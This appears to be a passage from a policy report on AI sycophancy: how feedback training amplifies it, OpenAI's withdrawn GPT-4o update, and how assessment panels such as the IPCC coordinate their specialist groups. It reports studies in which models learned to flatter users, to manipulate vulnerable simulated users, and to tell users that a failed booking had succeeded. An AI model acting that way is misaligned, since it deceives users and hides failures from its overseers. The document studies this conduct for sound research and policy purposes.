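If people sometimes choose an agreeable answer over a true one, the scores will reflect this, and the third step can amplify it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out by how much. Suppose that all answers agreeing with a user's false belief get one score and all answers correcting it get another. Their formula then reduces to:

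odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(β × gap)

The gap is the score for agreeing minus the score for correcting, and β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. In an invented example, a model agrees with a false belief in 20% of its answers, which is odds of one to four. People prefer the agreeing answer 62% of the time, which means a gap of 0.5 in the most widely used scoring method. If β is 1, the trained model agrees 29% of the time. If β is 4, it agrees 65% of the time, more than triple the original rate, even though people only mildly preferred agreement and nobody asked for flattery.

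If people usually prefer the correction, the gap in the formula is negative and the same training makes the chatbot franker. If the model almost never agrees with the false belief, training has little agreement to amplify. With a β of 4, a starting rate of 0.1% rises to only 0.7%.

To see how often reward models favour agreement, Shapira and his co-authors took factual questions and added a hint that the user believed a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that did not, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers repeatedly selected the highest-scoring answer from a larger batch, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others. Training on approval therefore produces flattery where agreement scores higher, but not in every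 case.

Shapira and colleagues also suspect that the problem is worse when people rate answers to their own questions, because someone with a mistaken belief will tend to prefer an answer that agrees with it. They have not tested this, but users who press a chatbot's thumbs-up button are rating answers to their own questions.

An earlier experiment suggests that such feedback can cause harm that averages hide. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model on thumbs-up ratings from simulated users, some of whom asked it for help with problems such as drug use. Even when only 2% of these users would reward harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from clues in their background and encouraged them, while giving the rest proper advice. Standard tests for sycophancy often showed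 little or no increase, and a company that looked only at average satisfaction could easily miss the harm. Because the researchers wrote the weaknesses into the simulated users, the experiment shows that this kind of training can produce such behaviour, but not how often it does.

### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because the update made the model too sycophantic. The company had released it on 24 and 25 April, when about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

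OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had relied too much on short-term feedback. On 2 May it published a longer explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The GPT‑4o update had combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

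Separate tests had therefore missed a joint effect, but they can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI also tested the combined model before releasing it:

| Check on the combined model | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of skills and personality | Generally good | Not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | Sycophancy can itself increase approval |
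| Hands-on testing by experts | Some thought the model "felt" slightly off | Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and they had no figures |
| Test for sycophancy | None | OpenAI had no such test in its release process |

OpenAI trained the update partly on thumbs-up ratings and also relied partly on them to judge it in the user trial, so the trial had the same flaw as the training. A reactor engineer would recognise this as a common-cause failure, because the fault in the model also disabled the check.

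OpenAI released the update despite the experts' unease because users had liked it, and later called this "the wrong call". In its account, the company says only that "we" decided, without identifying a person or team, so outsiders can't tell whether the people responsible for safety agreed or were even asked.

Divided responsibility partly explains what happened. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but this work was not yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered malicious use and, for the most advanced models, dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. OpenAI admitted that it reviewed a model's general behaviour less formally. Because it did not treat personality as a safety issue, the experts had only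 an impression to weigh against favourable numbers.

However, the update does not fully meet the test for blaming a division. Nobody had measured how sycophantic the new version was, so there was no result that one team had and another lacked. The decision-makers received a warning and overruled it, much as the glacier claim stayed in the IPCC's Asia chapter after reviewers objected. The immediate cause was a poor decision, which the division made easier by leaving the case against release weak. Commercial pressure may also have contributed, since a chatbot that people like is good for business, but a company's account of its own mistake is unlikely to settle whether it did.

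OpenAI's remedies address both causes. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let behaviour problems block a release, and to act on experts' impressions even when the metrics looked good.

The update was also misaligned in a fairly strict sense, because OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, included an instruction not to be sycophantic. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) he was concerned that the model so clearly had "different goals than they want for it". But the users in the trial liked it. If alignment means doing what both developers and users intend, somebody has to decide whether users intend to get the answer that pleases them now or the one they would be glad of later.

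### Sycophancy in the UN panel's report

The July 2026 report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI covers sycophancy mainly in three sections. Section 2.7, among the cross-cutting findings, discusses it alongside persuasion. The other two are domain sections, 3.4 on security and 3.6 on individual flourishing and child safety.

| Section | What the panel reports | What someone who read only this section would miss |
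|---|---|---|
| 2.7, persuasion and shared reality | People prefer agreement; flattery can encourage paranoid or suicidal thinking in vulnerable users; it is an alignment and security failure that attackers can exploit | How widely people use chatbots for therapy, and how training turns a preference into behaviour |
| 3.4, security | Sycophancy is a prominent alignment risk, alongside bias, deception and loss of control | What sycophancy is, why it arises and whom it hurts |
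| 3.6, flourishing and child safety | At least 24% of American adults use chatbots for therapy or companionship; studies document harmful responses in 9% of interactions; court cases link failures to respond properly to suicidal thoughts with deaths | That sycophancy is an alignment failure, which developers can reduce by changing what they reward |

These gaps could affect what a government does. A health ministry that read only section 3.6 might pay for warnings and crisis lines without asking developers how they use thumbs-up ratings. A security agency that read only section 3.4 would find the word "sycophancy" in a list and have no reason to act on it. Section 3.5, which covers persuasion in more detail, does not mention sycophancy.

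But the panel states the risk openly. In section 2.7 it connects, in a single paragraph, the preference for agreement, the danger to vulnerable people and the failure of alignment, and it warns that systems "rewarded for validation rather than accuracy or care remain largely ungoverned". The executive summary also links sycophancy to deaths. Readers who go straight to their own subject could miss these connections, and busy officials may well read the report that way.

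One phrase in section 2.7 could still mislead officials. The panel writes that chatbots developed flattery in order to prolong conversations and create emotional attachment. The mechanism that Shapira and his co-authors describe requires only that raters somewhat prefer agreement, and neither the chatbot nor the company needs to have such a purpose. Officials who look for companies that set out to make users dependent may therefore overlook a company whose chatbot flatters users because it was trained on what they liked.

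### How far apart the research fields are

Assessment bodies review published research, so a split between fields could separate the evidence before any working group sees it. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured the split between AI safety and AI ethics. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on one or both subjects from about 102,000 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then mapped co-authorship among people with at least two papers in the sample.

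Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of co-author links were within a single field. For two fields of similar size, choosing co-authors at random would give about 50%, so the separation is real. Researchers in different fields were also harder to connect through chains of co-authors. Only 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the field labels were shuffled at random.

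The headline figure makes the gap look wider than it is, though. Of the 4,564 authors in the network, 51% had used keywords from both fields, and Roytburg and Miller classed them as mixed. The percentages they report for safety (73.5%), ethics (68.2%) and both together (83.1%) are exactly consistent with each other if every link counted joins two authors each labelled as safety or ethics. The headline figure therefore appears to describe specialists, or to depend on how the study assigned the other authors to a field.

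Roytburg and Miller also conclude that the two fields depend on a few people to connect them. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest chains between safety and ethics, but they still lay on 52.9% when the labels were shuffled. Most of this dependence is therefore a general feature of the network, in which a few people have many co-authors, and is not specific to safety and ethics. Co-authorship also can't be used to tell who reads whose work, which matters more for an assessment than who writes together.

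In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify the content of 69,290 papers from ten conferences over the same six years. Safety papers grew from 0.5% to 6.4% of accepted papers, overtaking ethics papers. Only 11% of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race, and none named Black communities.

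The contrast between 11% and 78% depends partly on definitions. Silva and Oduro assigned each paper to only one class. They defined ethics as research on harms that AI causes to people and groups, and safety as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse and loss of control. A paper on how chatbots discriminate would therefore usually count as ethics, whoever wrote it. The near absence of race from safety papers is harder to explain this way, because research on misuse or alignment could easily cover whether some groups suffer more than others.

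In *AI Safety for Everyone*, a systematic literature review, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) found that AI safety is broader than its reputation for studying only extreme future dangers. They drew on safety research in aviation and hospitals, which has always included ordinary accidents. On their view, testing whether a chatbot flatters distressed people is safety research, and an assessment body that classifies it as ethics is relying more on a label than on a real difference between the two fields.

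Sycophancy research covers both technical safety and ethics fairly well. Cheng and her co-authors come from computer science, psychology and human-computer interaction, and they examined both the models' behaviour and its effect on people. Such work is less common because the fields are separate, but it does happen.

### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts from present harm

Some of the distance between the fields comes from a dispute about priorities. Critics of AI safety argue that talk of human extinction diverts limited money, talent and public attention from people whom AI is already harming. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public weighs such risks, quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

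Most leading developers have published frameworks that require extra safeguards once a model develops certain dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons. Silva and Oduro criticize these frameworks more specifically because few of them include a similar trigger for discrimination. NVIDIA's and Cohere's are exceptions. OpenAI's release process in 2025 similarly had formal tests for weapons but none for flattery.

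Many safety researchers reply that the ethics field neglects the worst outcomes. Asked in 2023 about dangers such as biometric surveillance, Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said that extinction might be close and that other issues would not matter once everyone was dead. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said the same year that AI replacing humans as the dominant intelligence was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. As an example of this neglect in policy, Roytburg and Miller cite UNESCO's recommendations on AI ethics, which do not address long-term catastrophic risk.

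Much of this disagreement is about probability. If extinction is fairly likely this century, even a small reduction in the risk is worth a great deal. If nobody can estimate the probability at all, there is a stronger case for working on harms with known victims. But even someone who accepts Tegmark's ranking need not spend everything on the larger danger. The choice depends on how much good one more researcher or another million dollars would do in each field. A test for discrimination may be cheap and effective, while nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligent system.

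Others argue that the two kinds of harm are connected. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive existential risks, such as a sudden takeover by a very capable system, from accumulative ones, in which smaller harms gradually weaken economies and political institutions until they collapse under a shock they could once have absorbed. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) similarly argues that today's systems can worsen other threats to humanity, but doesn't estimate by how much. Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher, who also want to end the quarrel, would evaluate particular risks separately from the politics around them. They warn that a society that can't think about both kinds of risk at once may fail to manage either.

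Sycophancy partly supports the idea that present harms and alignment risks share causes. In another simulation by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot's booking tool failed, and users gave the chatbot poor ratings when it admitted this. It learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. For a traveller this is an ordinary consumer harm, but safety researchers also fear that more capable agents will learn to hide failures from the people who rate them. In both cases the cause is that the system is rewarded for approval instead of for doing the job. Many present harms have little to do with this mechanism. When someone makes a sexual deepfake of a classmate, for example, the system does exactly what its user wants.

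Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the critics' claim about distraction more directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In 2024, they ran three experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All then rated various risks.

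Reading about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result just short of statistical significance after the researchers corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. The effect disappeared in the third and largest experiment, where such readers rated the impact 0.11 points higher. People in every group of that experiment considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

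This is good evidence that ordinary readers can worry about more than one thing at once, though a few headlines can't reproduce the effect of years of coverage. It is much weaker evidence about governments, companies and universities, which have fixed budgets and must spend less on one thing to spend more on another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions.

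Silva and Oduro's count of conference papers offers a rough check on one institution. The ethics conferences accepted 138 papers in 2020 and 459 in 2025, growing slightly faster than the whole sample, which almost tripled. They grew while safety research was also expanding enormously. They might have grown faster still if safety had attracted less money, and the count doesn't measure the papers' influence.

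Attention to catastrophe may not have caused the neglect of present harm, even if the two did rise together. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests a simpler explanation for some of the pattern, which is that ChatGPT's success increased investment in AI, which in turn increased worry about where AI was heading. OpenAI's lack of a test for sycophancy fits this doubt, since nothing in the company's account suggests that work on biological weapons risks used up the time or money for one.

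### Choices that measurement cannot settle

Even if safety and ethics researchers worked together perfectly and knew everything about how a chatbot behaves, they would still have to decide how frank it should be. Suppose a company can choose between two settings. With the gentle one, the chatbot encourages 50 in every million users to do something dangerous. With the strict one, that number falls to 10, but the chatbot also challenges 20,000 people whose judgement was sound, including some who are trying to leave a violent partner. Engineers can measure these effects but can't calculate which setting is better, because that depends on how much one serious harm counts against many smaller ones, and on whether it matters that different people suffer them.

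Even measuring sycophancy depends on values. Cheng and her co-authors judged the models against advice from Reddit and professional columnists. In an earlier version of their paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) noted that this advice probably reflects American norms, and that ideal behaviour will vary between people and cultures. For example, families may disagree about whether a chatbot that tells a young man to defer to his father is being wise or spineless. Researchers who compared the same model with different advice would get a different figure for how sycophantic it is.

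One proposed remedy involves a similar choice. Shapira and his co-authors propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. They prove which correction changes the trained model least while keeping it from agreeing more often than it did before that training. But the earlier rate is not necessarily the right one. A developer could aim for half of it and accept a chatbot that sounds more argumentative. The method also requires identifying false beliefs, which is possible for the capital of France but often not for who was at fault in a quarrel.

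OpenAI recognised part of this difficulty when it withdrew the update, saying that "a single default can't capture every preference". It planned to let users choose among several personalities and to look for more democratic ways of setting the default. Choice works well for matters of taste, such as a chatbot's formality, but less well for sycophancy, because people tend to prefer the flattering version, and those whom it would harm most may be especially keen to choose it. Whether a company should overrule them is an old question about paternalism that better training methods will not resolve.

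A vote would also raise the problem of who takes part. When someone asks a chatbot about a quarrel with a sister, the sister has an interest in the answer too, but she doesn't rate it and may not even use the chatbot. A company that learns only from its users' feedback has already decided, perhaps without noticing, that her interests don't count.

Technical facts still limit which choices are available. An ethics committee might recommend that chatbots be franker with vulnerable people and more relaxed with everyone else. A model would then have to recognise who is vulnerable, and the experiment by Williams et al. suggests that a model able to do this could also learn to exploit those people. Before the committee could responsibly make the recommendation, it would need engineers to tell it how large that danger is. The engineers would need the committee to decide how many mistaken warnings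 to healthy users are acceptable to keep one person from harm.

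## The case for separate groups and the ways of connecting them

Engineers and an ethics committee can answer each other's questions without drafting the same chapter, so an assessment body can either keep them in separate groups that share what they know or put them in one team. Separate groups have advantages, and the IPCC has spent almost thirty years trying to connect its own groups while keeping those advantages. Judging by its record, a connection needs a place in the report and somebody responsible for it, and providing both takes a lot of authors' time.

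### Why specialists work apart

In October 2010, governments were considering reforms to the IPCC after the InterAcademy Council's review. The UK government, in *UK response to the recommendations of the Inter-Academy Council review* (2010), supported stronger central management but defended the three working groups as the IPCC's "strongest asset". It argued that this structure had kept the IPCC close to the researchers whose work it reviewed, which had led to four high-quality assessments. It said central staff should help the groups work rather than restrict them.

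This argument rests only on experience with separate groups. The IPCC was divided into three from the start, so nobody could know how a merged body would have done. The UK also conceded that people increasingly held the IPCC accountable as a single body, and that readers would benefit from a more unified treatment of uncertainty, though it expected achieving this to be very difficult in practice.

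Ties to a discipline help because a research community can prepare evidence before an assessment begins. In a planning document for its seventh assessment, the IPCC (2025) describes how the World Climate Research Programme, which coordinates climate projections, supports review papers that will simplify the assessment authors' work. The mitigation group has strong links with researchers who build integrated assessment models. A merged group could try to keep such ties, but researchers will probably do more for a group they regard as their own.

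Dividing the work also keeps the reading manageable. In 2022, researchers published about 135 papers on climate change a day, and the rate doubles over a seven-year assessment cycle. No author can follow all of that, and an author who tried to cover all three groups' subjects would know each less well.

Specialists who work together can also catch mistakes that a mixed team would miss. Suppose an engineer reports that an AI agent broke a rule in 1% of tests. A second engineer might object that the agent recognised the tests and behaved better than it would in real use. In a team of one engineer, one economist and one lawyer, perhaps nobody could raise that objection, and all three would then use the wrong figure.

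Removing one boundary does not get rid of gaps either. For the sixth assessment, the physical science group reorganised its chapters so that each combined several kinds of evidence. Connors, Pirani and colleagues (2023) found in *IPCC Working Group I Sixth Assessment Report Authors’ Survey* that most authors liked the result. But some complained that evidence about ancient climates and the evaluation of climate models had become harder to find, and that coordination on clouds had started late. Several teams have to remember to cover a subject that no longer has its own chapter.

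Separate reports may also limit how far a political dispute can spread. Governments approve each group's summary line by line, so a government that objects to a finding about climate policy can hold up the mitigation summary without reopening the finding that people are warming the planet. O'Reilly and colleagues watched an Indian delegate repeatedly insist that the mitigation authors describe every scenario as "global" and "modeled". In a merged report, such objections could have delayed the rest of the report.

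The protection is far from complete. The same delegate had objected to the scenarios in the physical science summary, and its authors responded by adding that the IPCC was neutral about the assumptions behind them. Hughes describes a 1995 meeting where governments were approving an earlier physical science summary. Observers saw an American industry group in contact with the Saudi and Kuwaiti delegations, which appeared to be delaying the session. The IPCC later restricted what outside organisations could do at these meetings. Physical scientists were a target because their findings had political consequences, even when published in a separate report.

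This argument is even weaker for the UN's AI panel, because governments do not approve its text. But the panel's members have to agree on one joint report. Merging the groups more closely would delay a finding about disobedient AI agents if members had to settle a dispute about jobs before publishing it.

### Three ways for fields to work together

What a merged group would lose depends on how its members work together. In 2008, Andrew Barry and colleagues described three modes of interdisciplinary work. In the service-subordination mode, researchers from one field set the problem and those from other fields supply what the first group asks for. In the integrative-synthesis mode, researchers combine knowledge from their fields into one framework. In the agonistic-antagonistic mode, researchers from each field challenge the assumptions of the others.

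All three ways of connecting groups could occur in the IPCC. Physical scientists have traditionally defined the climate problem and left social scientists to add the human consequences, which may explain some of the tension between the two groups. In its sixth assessment, the IPCC mainly pursued a common framework, built on ideas such as resilience and vulnerability that describe people and nature together. Individual authors could still challenge each other while drafting.

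A common framework can exclude a dissenting view even if nobody deletes it. In its fifth assessment, the IPCC treated climate risk as the product of a hazard such as a flood, the people and property exposed to it, and their vulnerability. An author can use this framework to report that poverty makes floods more harmful. But one expert on urban risk told O'Reilly and her co-authors that in poor African cities, failed development did more harm than environmental change "by orders of magnitude". In some neighbourhoods, even a little ordinary rain leaves sewage standing in the streets. The expert's main claim, that poverty is the larger danger, does not fit easily into a framework where poverty counts only as something that worsens a climate hazard.

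The same thing could happen in an AI assessment that measured risk only by multiplying the chance that agents are misaligned by the share of work that firms give them. Suppose a warehouse uses perfectly obedient agents to watch its staff constantly. The measured risk would be zero because the agents do exactly what their owner intends, and an ethics researcher who considered the surveillance harmful would have no way to record the harm. A separate ethics group could describe it in its own terms, even if nobody could combine its finding with the engineers' figures.

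Open disagreement avoids this loss but can leave readers with findings that don't fit together. One remedy is to publish the disagreement. Tebboth and Warren (2023), in *UEA Workshop on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC)*, report that participants thought seeking consensus could make authors too cautious, and cited the 2007 projections of sea-level rise as an example. They suggested minority reports, or marking contested statements with the number of countries that disagreed and their reasons. Only 25 people took part, 20 of them from the University of East Anglia (UEA), so their views may not be typical. The IPCC's principles already provide for explaining differing views and recording them on request, so the proposal would mostly extend an existing rule.

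### How the IPCC has connected its groups

In 1997 the IPCC set up a task group to supply all three working groups with consistent scenario data, but this did not solve the problem of old scenarios in the impacts report. The task group also advised on subjects that concerned several working groups, and members valued it as one of the few places where people from different groups could talk informally. But it had no control over authors. At a 2016 meeting about its future, a participant recalled that individual authors had to arrange their own collaboration during the fifth assessment, and others said that some leading authors had little or no contact with the task group. In 2018 the IPCC renamed it and narrowed its job mainly to managing data and scenarios.

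For the sixth assessment, the IPCC relied more on people who moved between groups. Some of them called themselves ambassadors and attended other groups' meetings. They had to overcome considerable mistrust. A climate modeller told O'Reilly and her co-authors that some older physical scientists considered research on the human side of climate change "wishy-washy". One ambassador, a mathematician, felt that impacts authors suspected him of wanting to impose his methods. By the second meeting they knew him, and the work became easier.

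Few people have the time and breadth of knowledge for this. The physical science report had 615 contributing authors, who supply text or figures to a chapter without joining its team. According to Connors and colleagues, 33 of them were also authors on the impacts report and eight on the mitigation report, about 7% in total. By comparison, 135 were on the physical science group's own author teams. The mitigation group relied on the physical science report's estimates of warming, but very few of its authors contributed to that report.

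The IPCC also built connections into the outlines that governments approved in 2017. The physical science report was to end with a chapter bringing together the climate hazards that the impacts group needed to estimate risk. The last chapter of the impacts report, on climate-resilient development, was to lead into the mitigation report. Authors could also write boxes of text that would appear identically in more than one report.

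The link between hazards and impacts seems to have worked, since physical science authors named it among the strengths of the new structure. Climate-resilient development did less well. In December 2024, a small group discussing topics for the next synthesis report voted on 13 of them, and this one received more votes against than for. The IPCC attributed this to people not yet knowing the broad meaning that the chapter had given the term.

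An outline cannot make authors cooperate, and a vice-chair of the physical science group told O'Reilly and her co-authors that authors could ignore the guidance and still write a good report. Cooperation was also harder where it was not in the outline. The impacts and mitigation groups both described equity in their summaries as a way of approaching their subject, but the word appeared in the agreed outlines of only two impacts chapters and no mitigation chapters. The IPCC later acknowledged that some parts of the assessment lacked any discussion of equity. All three groups covered overshoot, in which warming passes a limit and later falls below it again, but they assumed different amounts and lengths of overshoot because the studies available to them used different values.

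Joint special reports connected the groups most closely, because authors from all three worked in the same chapter teams. One political scientist found the work on the 1.5°C report "liberating" because everybody was "mixed up together, problem-solving", and many others told O'Reilly and her co-authors that it had been useful. This is consistent with how the report exposed the gap between the amount of carbon removal assumed in scenarios and the amount other researchers considered possible. Participants in the UEA workshop also thought that special reports broke down barriers between groups, and wanted more of them. But special reports add work. The sixth cycle, with three of them and a methodology report on top of the usual volumes, was the IPCC's busiest yet.

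The clearest intellectual result was a new definition of risk. The impacts and physical science groups agreed to include people's responses to climate change alongside hazard, exposure and vulnerability. If a town builds a sea wall that sends floodwater into the next village, the wall now counts as a source of risk as well as protection. The same addition would help an AI assessment, which would then count a rule that a clerk must approve every payment as a possible source of risk as well as a safeguard.

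Agreeing on the definition took hundreds of emails over many months. A physicist involved told O'Reilly and her co-authors that whenever it seemed settled, somebody would propose a change and the debate would start again. They reached agreement five days before the first full draft was due. The negotiation produced an idea that neither group had used before, but a body that reports every year would probably have time for only a few like it.

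### What authors said about coordination

A survey by Connors and colleagues shows how the people who did the coordinating viewed it. In February 2022 they sent 80 questions to all of the physical science report's 234 authors and review editors, and 152 (65%) replied. Two-thirds of the respondents were new to the IPCC. Of the 146 who answered a question about the report's new structure, 123 (84%) thought it suited the assessment well or completely.

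Forty-four people described what had helped them work with other groups. Many credited facilitators, who arranged calls, set timetables, guided discussion and recorded decisions. Facilitators could be authors, elected leaders or support staff. It also helped to start early, to include everyone whose work was affected, and to have space in the report for the result. If a relevant group was absent, the others might later have to repeat the discussion and change their decisions.

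For subjects that crossed groups, authors blamed failures on lack of time, different terminology, staggered timetables and divisions between groups that had become "artificial". For subjects that crossed chapters within the physical science group, they also mentioned personality clashes, trouble getting authors involved and the lack of a clear owner. Since subjects lacked a clear owner even within a single group, merging the groups of an AI panel would not by itself make anyone responsible for a shared subject.

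About 46% of authors wanted the next physical science report to be as integrated as the last, 38% wanted more integration, and 10% wanted to return to something like the old structure. Some of the last group thought the old structure was better organised and more focused on "hard science".

These answers deserve some caution. The survey's authors included leaders and staff of the physical science group, who had promoted integration and may have wanted it to look successful. They surveyed only their own group, so the results don't show whether impacts and mitigation authors felt like equal partners. People who had dropped out were unlikely to reply, and only 3% of respondents came from Africa, compared with 9% of the authors and editors. The answers about what helped are also only opinions, since nobody had compared subjects that had a facilitator with similar ones that didn't.

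One discussion group at the UEA workshop was more critical, complaining that the mitigation group does not draw on the other groups' modelling. That is overstated, because the mitigation authors do use emulators, but participants were right that many mitigation scenarios leave out the effects of warming.

The two sources also seem to disagree about staggering the three reports. Workshop participants suggested it to make the reports more consistent, while some authors in the survey complained that it made joint decisions harder. Both can be right, because a later group can use an earlier group's finished results, but people at different stages of drafting find it difficult to choose a definition or scenario together. An assessment body could have its groups make shared choices at the start and then publish in sequence.

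### What changed in the seventh assessment

The IPCC has adopted part of that approach. When 240 experts met in Kuala Lumpur in December 2024 to plan the seventh assessment, members of different groups met together in some sessions to discuss subjects such as finance, health, overshoot and scenarios. A smaller number also considered what the final synthesis would need. The IPCC wanted the groups' findings to be "synthesisable", because a synthesis can include only what the groups have assessed. One subject that emerged was how the cost of doing nothing about climate change compares with the costs and benefits of mitigation. The IPCC noted that the mixed sessions had not discussed it, although it concerns both the impacts and mitigation groups.

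The planners also had a list of seven formats for joint material. The IPCC had not used three of them in the sixth assessment: a full chapter written by a team from several groups, a common storyline for all three reports, and a joint annex other than a glossary. It had used the other four at least in part. For instance, the physical science group covered the climate side of scenarios, while the mitigation group covered emissions and society.

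In December 2025, more than 600 authors from all three groups began drafting together in Paris, at what the IPCC called its first joint meeting of this kind. The mitigation authors spent most of the week in their own chapter teams and some of it in sessions with other groups (IPCC, 2026). Later meetings were separate. The physical scientists met in Santiago in April 2026, and PINA, a Pacific news organisation, reported that the mitigation group had met online because of travel restrictions in the Middle East. The Paris meeting may have helped authors find the right colleagues in other groups, but no reports have been finished yet that could show whether it did.

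The dispute about the schedule could undo some of this. In early December 2026, governments postponed the decision again, until a March meeting in Singapore. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical science group, told Carbon Brief that the IPCC's announcement of the outcome was "optimistic" and even "misleading", because work could continue only under very difficult conditions. Authors who don't know when the other groups will publish can't easily plan to use their results. Some governments have also complained about overlapping and back-to-back reviews, according to another IPCC document (2026). A body that publishes one joint report avoids having to schedule reviews of separate ones.

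### Four designs for an AI assessment

An AI assessment body could connect its groups in at least four ways:

| Design | Cost | Speed | Form of hidden risk it addresses best | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate groups with a final synthesis | Little coordination while drafting, then an extra report | Slow | Findings in terms that nobody can combine, if groups agree on terms early | Yes, the IPCC |
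| Separate groups with open drafts | Reading time for every member | Fast | Evidence that arrives too late | Yes, the UN's AI panel |
| One writing team | Heavy demands on a few writers | Fast | Risks that every group omits | Yes, the International AI Safety Report |
| Shared scenarios with a named owner for each joint risk | Extra work before drafting, then a few people's time | Slower start, then fast | Risks that one group assumes away, and findings in terms that nobody can combine | Only in parts |

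The entries for cost and speed are judgments, because nobody has compared the designs on the same subject.

A final synthesis lets specialists do their own work, but it comes too late to fill gaps in the chapters. Its writers can point out that the engineers and economists used different scenarios, but by then neither group has time to repeat its analysis. For AI, the first group's findings may also be out of date before the synthesis appears.

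Open drafts let a new finding reach another group within days, but getting people to read them is difficult. Suppose 40 members belong to seven groups, each of which writes three drafts of 20 pages. A member who read every draft by the other six groups would read 360 pages. At 20 pages an hour, that takes 18 hours, or 720 hours for the whole panel. These figures are invented, but they suggest why members might open only the drafts they already know concern them. An economist who doesn't suspect that disobedience affects growth has little reason to open the engineers' draft.

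A single writing team is more likely to notice a subject that falls between two fields, because the same people plan the whole report. The IPCC's joint special reports had similar advantages, although their authors worked in many chapter teams. But the members of a single team may fit everything into one framework, with no separate group to object. A single team also works best on a limited subject. If it had to cover disease, copyright, employment and nuclear security, it would either grow until it needed groups of its own or rely heavily on outside advisers.

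The fourth design keeps the specialist groups but has them start from the same few scenarios, and gives each risk that spans several groups a single owner. One such risk is that hospitals can no longer draw up rotas without an agent. The panel first describes two futures, one with strong competition between AI companies and one with weak. The risk's owner then asks the engineers how often agents would fail in each future and how long repairs would take. The owner asks the economists how many hospitals would have no staff able to do the job, and the governance group whether any rule requires a manual alternative. If a group has no evidence, the owner records that in the report.

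This need not take more time than open drafts. If one member from each of the seven groups spent two eight-hour days on the scenarios, and owners spent 40 hours on each of five joint risks, the total would be 312 hours. An owner could also have added the missing caveat about disobedient agents to the economic forecasts in the UN panel's July report.

No major AI assessment appears to have used the whole design. The IPCC has tried the design's components separately, using shared scenarios since the 1990s and facilitators for some joint subjects in the sixth assessment. IPCC authors praised the facilitators and complained about subjects with no clear owner, which is the best evidence that naming an owner would help.

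Shared scenarios can also spread a mistake, as when the assumption of large-scale carbon removal spread from mitigation models to climate projections. An AI panel could reduce this risk by choosing scenarios that differ on the most doubtful assumption, such as whether people can reliably stop AI agents. It could also let any group publish results that don't use these scenarios.

Owners also need enough authority to insist on answers, since the IPCC's review editors failed to insist on them over the glacier claim. An owner might therefore be allowed to delay a section until its authors have answered a question in writing. If the authors still disagreed, the panel would publish both views. Otherwise the owner could become another person who obscures a dispute with wording that everyone accepts.

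The panel can't appoint an owner for a risk that nobody has noticed, so it would still need open drafts or outside reviewers to find new risks. It could test whether appointing owners helps by listing ten joint risks in its next annual report and appointing owners for five chosen at random. Reviewers who didn't know which five had owners could count the contradictions and unstated assumptions in the sections on each risk. Ten cases would be too few to detect a small benefit, but the panel would learn how many hours owners need and whether authors answer their questions.
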